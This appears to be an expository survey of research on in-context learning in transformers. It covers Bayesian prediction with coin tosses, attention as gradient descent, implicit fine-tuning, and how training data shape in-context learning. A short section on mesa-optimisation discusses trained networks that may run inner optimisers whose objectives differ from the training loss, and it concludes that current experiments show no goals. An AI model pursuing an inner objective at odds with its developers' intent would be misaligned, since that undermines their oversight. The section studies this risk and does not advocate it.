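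The other failure is more surprising, because training included every kind of coin in the target. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of coins that land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8, and somebody draws one coin for each sequence. The right predictor starts at 0.5. After ten heads, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are 4¹⁰, about a million to one, so the right predictor should give heads a probability of 0.8 and go no higher. The uniform-prior predictor gives 11/12, because it still gives weight to coins that land heads nearly every time.

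A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would make the predictor more cautious too early. The table gives the probability of heads in each case.

| Tosses so far | Right answer for the two-coin bag | Uniform prior, no prompt | Uniform prior, prompt of two heads and two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Three heads | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
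| Ten heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The prompt nearly corrects the prediction after ten heads but makes the earlier ones worse. More generally, a posterior that starts from a uniform prior has a single peak for any sequence of tosses, while the correct posterior for the bag has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, with nothing between them. Typical prompts narrow the range of tasks, but this target requires the model to remain uncertain between two specific biases.

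There are exceptions, which Genewein and colleagues call somewhat artificial. For example, if no training coin had a bias between 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave two separate groups of coins plausible. Genewein and colleagues also consider Solomonoff's mixture, an idealised predictor that covers every computable source of data. For any computable target, some prompt can bring the mixture close to it, but that prompt may have to be extremely long. Whether short prompts would be enough is an open problem.

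*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves something comparable for transformers: a single network of finite size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. That network is specially constructed, as are those in the universality proofs for prompt tuning, according to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025). These results don't contradict the Bayesian limits, because a predictor whose learned tasks include reading a program and running it can already compute any computable function. What a prompt can do depends on how general the learned tasks are. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the largest models may run quite complex algorithms in context, including learning algorithms. A mixture that includes such algorithms could do far more than look up stored answers.

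### Prompts compared with changes to the weights

Genewein and colleagues tested these predictions on two small networks, a transformer with a single attention layer and an LSTM, which is an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained both networks on sequences of 100 tosses from coins of every bias. They then adapted them to a target using sequences of 50 tosses and measured the excess loss over sequences of up to 200.

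The hard prompts were six ordinary tosses. Only 64 such prompts exist, so the researchers could try them all. The soft prompts were six learned vectors. Other methods changed either all the weights or only the input or output layer. In the transformer, another method added a LoRA correction to the weights.

When the target was a single coin of bias 0.2, soft prompts and several of the methods that changed weights reached the optimum in both networks, but the best hard prompt fell short. Under Laplace's rule, the predicted probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Six tosses with one head therefore give 2/8 = 0.25, and six tails give 1/8. Even from 0.25, one more head moves the prediction to 1/3. Soft prompts can do better because six learned vectors can put the network into a state that no six tosses would produce.

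When the target was the two-coin bag, no prompt of any kind reached the optimum. Soft prompts helped somewhat, but lengthening them to 25 vectors did not close the gap, whereas full fine-tuning and LoRA did. The soft prompts' failure adds support for the theory because its derivation covers only prompts made of real tokens. Soft prompts are inputs the network never received in training, so they might have reprogrammed it in ways the theory doesn't describe.

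Soft prompts brought a transformer with random weights close to the optimum, both on the two-coin bag and on coins of every bias, although its predictions got worse quickly after the fiftieth toss. An untrained LSTM barely improved. What training produces cannot explain the transformer's result, because its weights were untrained. Prefix tuning, by contrast, failed on a GPT-2 with random weights. The difference may lie in the task, because an attention head that spreads its attention evenly over the tosses comes close to computing the share of tosses that landed heads, which is nearly all the information needed to predict the next one.

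### From coins to documents

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the same idea to text. Documents tend to keep to one subject and format, which the paper models as a hidden "concept". For example, a Wikipedia biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such a document well, a model must infer the concept from the opening sentences. If a prompt then lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and ends with "Marie Curie was", the model can infer the same concept and continue with "Polish".

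The trouble is that no biography jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Prompts are unlikely text, so the ordinary theorems about Bayesian learning don't apply to them. Xie and colleagues proved a result for a simplified world in which each concept is a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. In-context learning reaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows, provided that for every rival concept θ

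Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

On the left, θ* is the prompt's true concept, and the sum measures how much its predictions differ from those of another concept, θ, over the tokens of one example. The right side bounds the error caused by the unnatural transitions between examples. If the inequality holds, the probability of each other concept relative to θ* shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Every token adds evidence, so longer examples help, and both the inputs and the labels help to identify the task. The proof also assumes that the training data included the prompt's concept.

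Xie and colleagues' synthetic dataset, GINC, has 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on it both learned in context, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50, a 4-layer transformer got 60.2 per cent right and a 16-layer one got 84.7 per cent. When the models were trained on only one concept, further examples no longer helped. Models trained on random transitions between tokens also failed to learn in context, so exposure to varied sequences was not enough.

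They then tested prompts from five random concepts that were absent from the training data, and in-context learning failed there too. In Pan and colleagues' terms, these networks could recognise tasks but showed no sign of learning new ones. Ideal Bayesian inference over a mixture of five tasks would fail in the same way. A model trained on a large part of the internet may behave differently, because networks can depart from the Bayesian pattern as their training tasks become more diverse.

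Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that in-context learning needs no special conditions such as concepts or a particular architecture. The training loss is a sum over positions in the text. The lowest possible loss at each position is the entropy of the next token given the tokens before it, which is the uncertainty a perfect predictor would still have. In a stationary process, one whose statistics don't depend on position, more context cannot raise this entropy on average. A model that reaches the lowest loss must therefore predict later tokens at least as well as earlier ones, and better if the extra context is informative.

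Experiments on small transformers trained to predict coin tosses confirmed the details. If all the training sequences come from one coin with a fixed bias, earlier tosses carry no information about later ones, and nothing resembling in-context learning appears. With many coins of different biases, the excess loss after ℓ tosses approaches 1/(2ℓ), so doubling the number of tosses halves it. The loss on one coin also depends on which other coins were in the training data. A network trained on coins of many biases predicts a fair coin less well after the first few tosses than before them, because an early head makes the heads-heavy coins more probable.

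The title suggests a broader result than the argument supports. Riechers and colleagues use "in-context learning" in the broad sense of Lampinen and colleagues, meaning that loss falls as context accumulates, and they restrict their claims to data like the training data. Their argument explains very well why all good predictors should adapt to familiar kinds of text, but it does not address whether a model can pick up a labelling rule unlike anything it was trained on.

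### Testing language models for coherence

For a commercial language model, nobody can write down the tasks or the prior, so comparing it directly with its own ideal predictor is impossible. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a property that should hold under any prior. They considered exchangeable data, in which the order of the items carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian predictor that treats data as exchangeable must satisfy the martingale property:

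p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k > 0

In words, its prediction for the next item has to equal its prediction for any later one. The coin predictor meets this condition. After three tails, it gives heads a probability of 1/5. If it then generates a toss itself, the toss is a head with probability 1/5, which raises the prediction to 1/3, or a tail with probability 4/5, which lowers it to 1/6. The average prediction is 1/15 + 2/15 = 1/5, the same as before. Generated tosses give no information about the coin, so on average they must not change the prediction.

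Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3 and GPT-4 a series of 50 coin tosses and had them generate either 25 or 100 more. On the short continuations, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. On the long ones, deviations were frequent. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on continuations half as long as the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test, written in ordinary language, about patients with symptoms and a disease. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, uncertainty shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian predictor's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

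They conceded in the same paper that language models can at best approximate Bayesian prediction, since nothing in a transformer enforces the martingale property. Small errors also accumulate over long continuations. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of deviating at each generated toss, the chance of at least one deviation in 100 tosses would be 63 per cent. They therefore gave more weight to tests on short continuations, which most models passed for coin tosses.

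In a related test, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of a set of everyday multiple-choice questions many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They note that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply more directly in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that a model whose predictions change with the order of the examples is not an exact Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data, and they measure how much this increases its prediction error. Before scoring, they mixed in 1 per cent of a uniform guess. After 256 random binary digits, the prediction error of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits per digit higher than that of the Bayesian predictor,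 and the error of the 14-billion-weight version was 0.011 higher. With four possible symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022. For comparison, the outcome of a fair coin toss is worth one bit.

These numbers are small, but 256 examples is a lenient test because by then predicting from the observed frequencies gives almost the same answer as the Bayesian formula. The two methods differ more on short sequences, because raw frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. Chlon and colleagues found the models closer to the Bayesian predictor on these sequences, which supports their case better than the headline figures do. The models matched the Bayesian predictor less closely when continuing pairs of numbers related by a noisy straight line, with an excess of 0.388 bits after 25 examples and 0.131 after 100.

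In other coin experiments, reported in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tried favoured heads before the prompt included any tosses. Stating the coin's bias in a sentence had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent. Including tosses in the prompt changed the predictions much more, roughly as Bayes' rule requires, although the fit improved when the researchers gave older tosses less weight.

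*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models one coin toss per turn of a conversation and compared their predictions with the formula (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in n tosses. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently overshot towards 0 or 1. This doesn't fit well with Genewein and colleagues' expectation that models approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, because it asked for a prediction of the next flip, which could lead a model trained to give the best answer to put most of its probability on the likelier side.

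Discounting old tosses isn't necessarily a failure of Bayesian reasoning either. In real text, sources change and recent words are often the better guide. A Bayesian predictor that allowed for a change of coin would favour recent tosses and would fail the martingale test. The test rejects the combination of Bayesian prediction and the assumption that order is irrelevant. Falck and colleagues state that assumption explicitly. A model that violates it can still mislead in applications where order is irrelevant, such as filling in missing patients in a clinical trial.

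### What an ideal predictor leaves open

This defence risks making the Bayesian claim trivial, because any model that assigns probabilities to sequences can be treated as Bayesian, with itself as the only member of its mixture. The claim is informative only when researchers specify the tasks and the prior, as they can with coins. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) therefore compares trained networks with the Bayesian predictor without assuming that they match it. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) measured the gap in small transformers trained on known families of tasks and found that it generally shrinks with more training prompts and longer contexts.

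Nothing comparable is available for a language model given an unfamiliar task, and the derivation can't substitute for it. In the derivation, training minimises average loss over the training text. Sequences that are very rare in that text barely affect the average, so two networks with almost the same loss may make quite different predictions on them. GINC's prompts are an example, because they are improbable as documents. A 12-layer transformer with a validation loss of 1.33 got 81.2 per cent of the prompts right, while an LSTM got 95.8 per cent even though its loss was slightly worse, at 1.35.

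The theory also leaves open how a network computes its predictions. A program that counts h heads in n tosses and returns (h + 1)/(n + 2) matches the Bayesian predictor exactly, although it contains no list of coins and never computes a posterior. Genewein and colleagues accept that a network might run regression or gradient descent internally and still give Bayesian answers. Such algorithms could make the same predictions on every familiar task but different predictions on a new one.

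## In-context learning as a learning algorithm run inside the network

Linear regression is a good way to test which algorithm a trained network runs, because statisticians understand the candidate algorithms well. Each task has a hidden list of coefficients w, and the correct output for an input x is the dot product w·x, found by multiplying each number in x by its coefficient and adding the results. The network receives some inputs with their outputs and must predict the output for one more input.

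Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer from scratch on prompts of this kind, without any text. The network had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. Each input was a list of 20 random numbers, and each prompt used new random coefficients. They compared the network with least squares, the method that picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Given 20 examples, least squares finds all 20 coefficients exactly. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

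The network must combine the examples in a way that also works for coefficients that weren't in its training data, because memorizing its training tasks can't explain this result. It was trained on about 32 million lists of coefficients, but even the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2.

Garg and colleagues then trained further networks on three harder kinds of function, again with 20 numbers per input.

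| Kind of function | Examples in prompt | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with only 3 non-zero coefficients | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees with four levels of yes-no questions | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training such a network on the examples) |

Lasso is a version of least squares that favours coefficients of zero, and XGBoost is a popular program for fitting trees. The transformer's lead on trees is less impressive because it was trained only on trees of exactly this kind, while XGBoost had only the 100 examples. XGBoost's error halved to 0.31 when it was given just the sign of each number, which is all these trees depend on.

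The linear network's error stayed at 0.004 when all 40 examples came from one region of the input space and the query usually came from another. Tripling the coefficients raised the error only to 0.028. But tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, and dividing them by three raised it to 0.30, although least squares solves both cases perfectly. The network also stopped improving after about ten examples when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. So it had learned something close to least squares for inputs like those in its training data, but it did worse on other inputs. The new tasks it could handle from few examples were also all of one kind.

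### One step of gradient descent as attention

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a specific algorithm that a transformer could use. The idea is that the network fits a small regression model to the examples by gradient descent, while its own weights stay fixed. For examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the small model's loss is

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

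and the gradient of this loss is Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. If w starts at zero, the gradient is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Gradient descent moves against it by a step of size η, which gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a query x_q is then

w·x_q = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

An attention head without the softmax is called linear attention. It multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query and adds up the results: Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q). If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the query is x_q and the values are ηyᵢ, this sum is exactly the prediction above. The head computes this prediction from the examples without computing w.

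Suppose the prompt has two examples, x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (0, 1) with y = −1, and the query is (1, 1). Each example's x has a dot product of 1 with the query, so with η = 1 the head outputs 2 − 1 = 1. The coefficients that generated these examples, 2 and −1, also give 1 for the query, so one step is enough.

A single step isn't enough if the inputs overlap. Suppose the coefficients are the same, but the examples are x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (1, 1) with y = 1, and the query is (0, 1). The dot products are 0 and 1, so the head outputs 1, while the right answer is −1. The error arises because a single step uses y = 1 to update both coefficients, without first subtracting the 2 that the other example shows comes from the first coordinate.

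Taking more steps improves the predictions if the steps are small enough. With η = 1, the procedure overshoots and the predictions get worse. With η = 0.5, the predictions for (0, 1) are 0.5, 0 and −0.125 after the first three steps and reach −0.81 after ten. Correcting for the overlap between the inputs gives the least-squares answer in one step. Let M = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which here is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the query x_q with M⁻¹x_q turns (0, 1) into (−1, 2). Its dot products with the two inputs are −1 and 1, so the head's sum is 2·(−1) + 1·1 = −1, which is the least-squares prediction.

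Inverting a matrix is difficult for one attention layer, but a layer can approximate the correction. Von Oswald and colleagues describe a variant of gradient descent, GD++, that also replaces each input x with x − γMx, where γ is a small number. Applying this correction once to the example with γ = 0.3, then taking a step of size 1, gives a prediction of −0.41, which is still wrong but has the right sign.

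### What trained networks do

Hand-built weights show only that a transformer could run the algorithm. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that the algorithm needs particular weights, which training might not find.

A single layer of linear attention does learn to perform a step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on regression tasks with ten examples each and compared it with one they had built by hand to perform that step. After a correction for overall scale, the two sets of weight matrices looked the same. Averaging them gave a layer with the same loss, which would be unlikely if the two layers worked differently. The trained layer also overshoots on larger inputs, as gradient descent does when its step size is too big, because the step size fixed in its weights suits inputs between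 −1 and 1. Something similar may explain why Garg and colleagues' network failed on tripled inputs, though that network was much deeper and used softmax.

More realistic networks match gradient descent less closely. Trained networks with five linear layers did better than five plain steps of gradient descent. They matched GD++ closely, but only after the researchers tuned η and γ separately for every layer. Averaging the weights now increased the loss. With the softmax restored, a single head couldn't match even one gradient step. Two heads came closer by subtracting one output from the other, which cancels most of an unwanted term that the softmax adds, but they still didn't match it.

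The construction also assumes that each input shares a position with its output, whereas in a normal prompt the output follows the input. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on normal prompts. Its loss fell to the level of one gradient step just after the first layer began to depend strongly on the neighbouring token. They concluded that the first layer copies each output into the position of its input and the second performs the gradient step. Induction heads depend on similar copying between neighbouring tokens.

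Few interesting tasks are linear in their raw inputs, but the layers that process each position separately can first turn the inputs into more useful features. Suppose earlier layers had reduced each restaurant review to +1 for praise or −1 for complaint, and that "plim" counts as +1 and "dask" as −1. For the review of the dessert, each of the four demonstrations then adds 1·1 or (−1)·(−1) to the sum. The total is 4, so the answer is "plim". This calculation could equally be called a vote in which similar reviews count for a label and dissimilar ones against it. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that a single gradient descent step from zero weights is equivalent to kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that averages known outputs, weighted by similarity. They argue that describing the process as gradient descent is useful only with several layers, where later steps can correct earlier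 ones.

### How depth and noise change the algorithm

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary softmax transformers on regression with eight numbers per input, then compared the networks' predictions with those of textbook methods. Least squares came closest to the predictions of a 16-layer network for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the network's predictions agreed with the fit that has the smallest coefficients, which least squares conventionally picks.

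When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the best description changed to ridge regression, which minimises

Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The extra term pulls the coefficients towards zero. For a single example with x = 1 and y = 2, least squares gives a coefficient of 2, and ridge regression with λ = 1 gives 1. If the coefficients have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², the best choice is λ = σ²/τ². This λ also best described the network at every noise level tested. Ridge regression with this λ gives the Bayesian answer for these tasks, so the two accounts of in-context learning are compatible here.

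On data without noise, a one-layer network was closest to a single step of gradient descent, although the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can run gradient descent and that it can also update an exact ridge solution one example at a time. With enough steps, both methods give nearly the same predictions, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them in the deepest networks.

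They therefore trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to recover certain quantities from the activations of a network that solved problems with four numbers per input. The probes could recover the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ from around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients from around layer 12. This order fits both gradient descent, whose first step computes that sum, and the exact least-squares formula, w = M⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which also uses it. The probes had to be non-linear to work well, whereas the constructions store these quantities in a directly readable form. A successful probe also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

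### Whether language models do the same

All these networks were trained only on regression prompts. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the bolder claim that language models trained on ordinary text also learn in context by a kind of gradient descent. They too drop the softmax, so the demonstrations add Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) to a head's output. This equals (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q, so the head behaves as if the demonstrations had added the matrix in brackets to its weights. Gradient descent changes a linear layer by a matrix of the same form, Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is an error signal. By analogy, Dai and colleagues call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

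The analogy is incomplete because the equations for a language model's attention head contain no loss, and nothing in them makes the values behave like errors. In real gradient descent, eᵢ measures how a loss changes with the layer's output. The values do behave like errors in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, because the researchers chose the weights to produce that behavior.

Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on six text-classification tasks, using two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They gave each model up to 32 examples, either as demonstrations or as fine-tuning data. To keep the comparison close, fine-tuning made one pass through the examples and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. Fine-tuning corrected some of the test items that the original model got wrong. Demonstrations also corrected 86 per cent of these items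 in the smaller model and 89 per cent in the larger one.

This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because demonstrations worked much better than fine-tuning overall. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5 per cent without examples, 73.9 after fine-tuning and 92.7 with demonstrations. Demonstrations therefore corrected at least three quarters of the untouched model's errors. These would be likely to include most of the few errors that fine-tuning corrected, even if the two methods had little in common.

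A second measure compared the directions in which the two methods changed the outputs of the attention layers. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, against about zero for random changes. This puts the two changes about 78 degrees apart, compared with 90 degrees for unrelated changes. The resemblance is real but faint, and two methods that both improve a model at the same task could easily be this similar.

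Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue against the claim. They point out that researchers had been confusing two hypotheses: that some set of transformer weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent, and that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do. The regression studies support the first but provide little evidence about the second.

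Their main argument is that shuffling the demonstrations in a prompt often changes a language model's answer, whereas shuffling the examples has no effect on standard gradient descent, which averages over all of them. In LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, reordering eight news-classification demonstrations changed the output probabilities more than reordering the examples did in fine-tuning, whether with standard gradient descent or two common variants. Shen and colleagues also found that the ten most probable next tokens matched more closely between two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders than between either prompt and a fine-tuned model.

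They also argue, less convincingly, that the hand-built key and query matrices would be over 99.99 per cent zeros at LLaMA's size, while the real ones are far less sparse. A network could do the same computation in rotated coordinates, where hardly any entry would be zero, and von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices matter.

The fine-tuning experiments have limits too. In the main comparison, Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes on at most eight examples, which invites overfitting. Accuracy on the news task was 42 per cent with eight examples and 69 per cent with 512. They changed either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer, and acknowledge that they couldn't search for every possible smaller model inside it. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that demonstrations act like fine-tuning, but a language model might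 still contain something like a regression solver that works on its internal features, which these experiments couldn't have found.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a result that sounds like the strongest support yet for implicit fine-tuning. It needs neither linear attention nor any special weights. Let a be the attention layer's output for a query token on its own, and a′ its output for the same token when the prompt also contains some context. The next part of the network multiplies this output by a weight matrix W. Now define

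ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. Replacing W with W + ΔW therefore makes the network without the context give exactly the same output as the original network with the context. For instance, if W is the identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 2), then ΔW has a 2 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to full stacks of layers and confirm it numerically in a ten-layer network, where the two versions agree to about one part in a million.

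They also show that adding context tokens one by one changes W in a series of steps that has the form of gradient descent. But they acknowledge that this form means little by itself, because any series of additions can be written this way. For example, adding 3 to a running total w is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −3w. The theorem holds even for an untrained network or a prompt without examples. It also holds when a recurrent network replaces attention, although in their experiments the implied changes then did not settle as the context grew.

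The formula for ΔW is true of every network, good or bad at learning, so it can't explain why some of them learn well. The finding about one-layer linear attention is evidence of what training made the network do, because training could have produced different weights and the hypothesis correctly predicted errors on inputs outside the training range. Dherin and colleagues also have some evidence of this kind, since the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning, but it comes from a model trained on linear regression. None of these studies reports a comparable result for a language model. Behrouz and colleagues describe a transformer's in-context learning as the solution of a regression problem on its tokens, but this is a way of looking at the architecture and also leaves open what training has made the network do.

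Because ΔW depends on the query, no single change to the weights can replace a prompt exactly. Dherin and colleagues computed ΔW for up to 100 queries and fitted one fixed change to all of them. In a one-layer regression network, this change worked better on new queries as they fitted it to more queries. If the method carried over to language models, it could approximate a prompt's effect with a lasting change to the weights.

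### Mesa-optimisation

A trained model that itself runs an optimiser is called a mesa-optimiser, a term from Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The base optimiser is the training procedure, which adjusts the weights to lower the training loss. The mesa-optimiser has its own objective, which might differ from the training loss because no engineer specified it. This possible difference is why the idea interests people who work on AI safety.

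Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, applied the term to in-context learning. Earlier regression studies had explicitly trained networks to learn from example pairs, so it was not very surprising that they did. In this study, the networks were trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models are. The sequences came from simple dynamical systems, in which a hidden rule turns each list of numbers into the next. Each pair of consecutive items therefore serves as an example of the rule. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, the pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 8). The multiplier with the smallest squared error is 2, so the next number should be 16.

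The hypothesis was that the network fits a model Φ to the pairs so far by reducing

Σₜ ½‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

and then applies Φ to the latest item. For this it would first have to bring neighbouring items together, and the first layer of the trained networks did so: a simple linear decoder could recover the previous item from its output almost perfectly. Von Oswald and colleagues report that later layers then behave like a gradient-based solver, and that the same machinery can learn new tasks from demonstrations. They chose the word "mesa-optimiser" to stress that the network acquired this procedure through training, since nothing in the design of a transformer puts it there.

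The result makes one part of the safety argument more credible, namely that training a network purely to predict can give it an internal procedure that reduces an error the training objective didn't specify. The solver reduces the error on the numbers in its context by adjusting only Φ, which exists in the activations and disappears with the sequence. It doesn't choose actions or favour one state of the world over another, so it would be a mistake to read it as a small version of an AI system with its own aims.

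The inner and outer objectives can differ even here. If a sequence doubles three times and then starts halving (1, 2, 4, 8, 4), a solver that fits one multiplier to all four pairs of consecutive numbers gets about 0.87 and predicts 3.5, although 2 would be the better forecast. This is just a mistake, because the solver has no means of steering anything towards its own objective. To show evidence of a goal, a model would have to bring about the same outcome by different means in different situations, including some where that outcome no longer served its training objective. None of the regression experiments lets a network do this, so they can't settle whether larger models have goals.

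## Which training data produce in-context learning

The regression networks of Garg and colleagues had little to gain from memorising, but a language model's training text repeats many facts and phrases. The model can lower its loss by storing them in its weights or by using what came earlier in the passage. Several groups have trained small networks on data where both strategies work, changing one property of the data at a time to see which strategy the network learns.

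### Clustered repetition and rare items

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence had eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the network had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could predict the ninth label by memorising which label went with each character. In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight, so the network could also copy its label from earlier in the sequence.

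To test in-context learning, the researchers showed the networks four drawings of each of two characters absent from training, with the labels 0 and 1 randomly assigned to the two characters. To test memory, they asked for the label of a familiar character that didn't appear earlier in the sequence. The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the better the networks learned in context and the less they memorised. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 with rotated and mirrored copies, had the same effect. So did giving each character several possible labels, with only one used throughout each sequence. More varied drawings of the same character also helped, which surprised the researchers because variation makes the task harder. The variation seems to hinder memorising more than copying.

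Ordinary text has all of these properties. A given surname is absent from most documents, but a document that mentions it may repeat it ten times. A word with several meanings, such as "bank", usually keeps one meaning within a passage.

Most of these networks either memorised or learned in context. To get both in one network, Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the r-th most common character proportional to 1/r^α. At α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the network memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from context. With equal frequencies it memorised nothing, and with a much steeper skew it lost in-context learning. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) describes a related trade-off. Its theory, which they checked on simulated random processes, implies that including more extreme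 tasks in training helps a model pick the right task when test conditions change, but makes it generalise worse when training data are scarce.

Recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, stayed at chance on the in-context test. But LSTMs did well on the synthetic documents of Xie and colleagues, so recurrent networks can do some kinds of in-context learning. Attention may matter most when the answer depends on retrieving a specific earlier item.

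### In-context learning can fade

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated this experiment with up to 50 million training steps instead of 500,000. All the sequences were bursty, so copying always gave the right answer. In-context learning appeared, peaked and faded, while memorising slowly took its place. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the change.

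The decline was slower with more characters, and it started later when α was 1. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, but the network then memorised little or nothing.

Singh and colleagues suspect that in-context learning and memorising compete for space in the residual stream. Wider networks, which have more of that space, lost in-context learning more slowly. When the data allowed only one strategy, extra width consistently improved memorising but not in-context learning, so its benefit on data that allowed both probably came from reduced competition. They conjecture that memorising eventually replaces in-context learning because softmax attention always leaves a little weight on the wrong drawings, so copying a label from the context can never be quite as certain as recalling a memorised one.

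They did not test large language models, and they suggest that the many rare words in text may delay the loss of in-context learning in those models. Their training also repeated its data more. Fifty million sequences of nine drawings, taken from a set of 32,000, show each drawing about 14,000 times on average, and more if each step uses several sequences. Language models usually see most of their text far fewer times. The result is a good reason to test for in-context learning during long training runs, but it is weak evidence that large models are about to lose it.

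### The number and range of tasks

Linear regression makes it possible to say exactly what a memorising network should do. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed set of M tasks, each with its own list of eight coefficients, and gave up to 16 noisy examples per prompt. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss estimates the coefficients as a weighted average of the M lists:

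ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance. This is the Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only the training tasks, whereas ridge regression is the Bayesian predictor whose prior is a normal distribution over the coefficients.

Suppose each task has only one coefficient, its slope. The training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3, and the new task has a slope of 5. A weighted average of 1 and 3 cannot exceed 3, however many examples the prompt contains. With a noise variance of 0.25, ridge regression estimates 5/1.25 = 4 from the single example x = 1, y = 5, and 50/10.25 = 4.88 from ten such examples.

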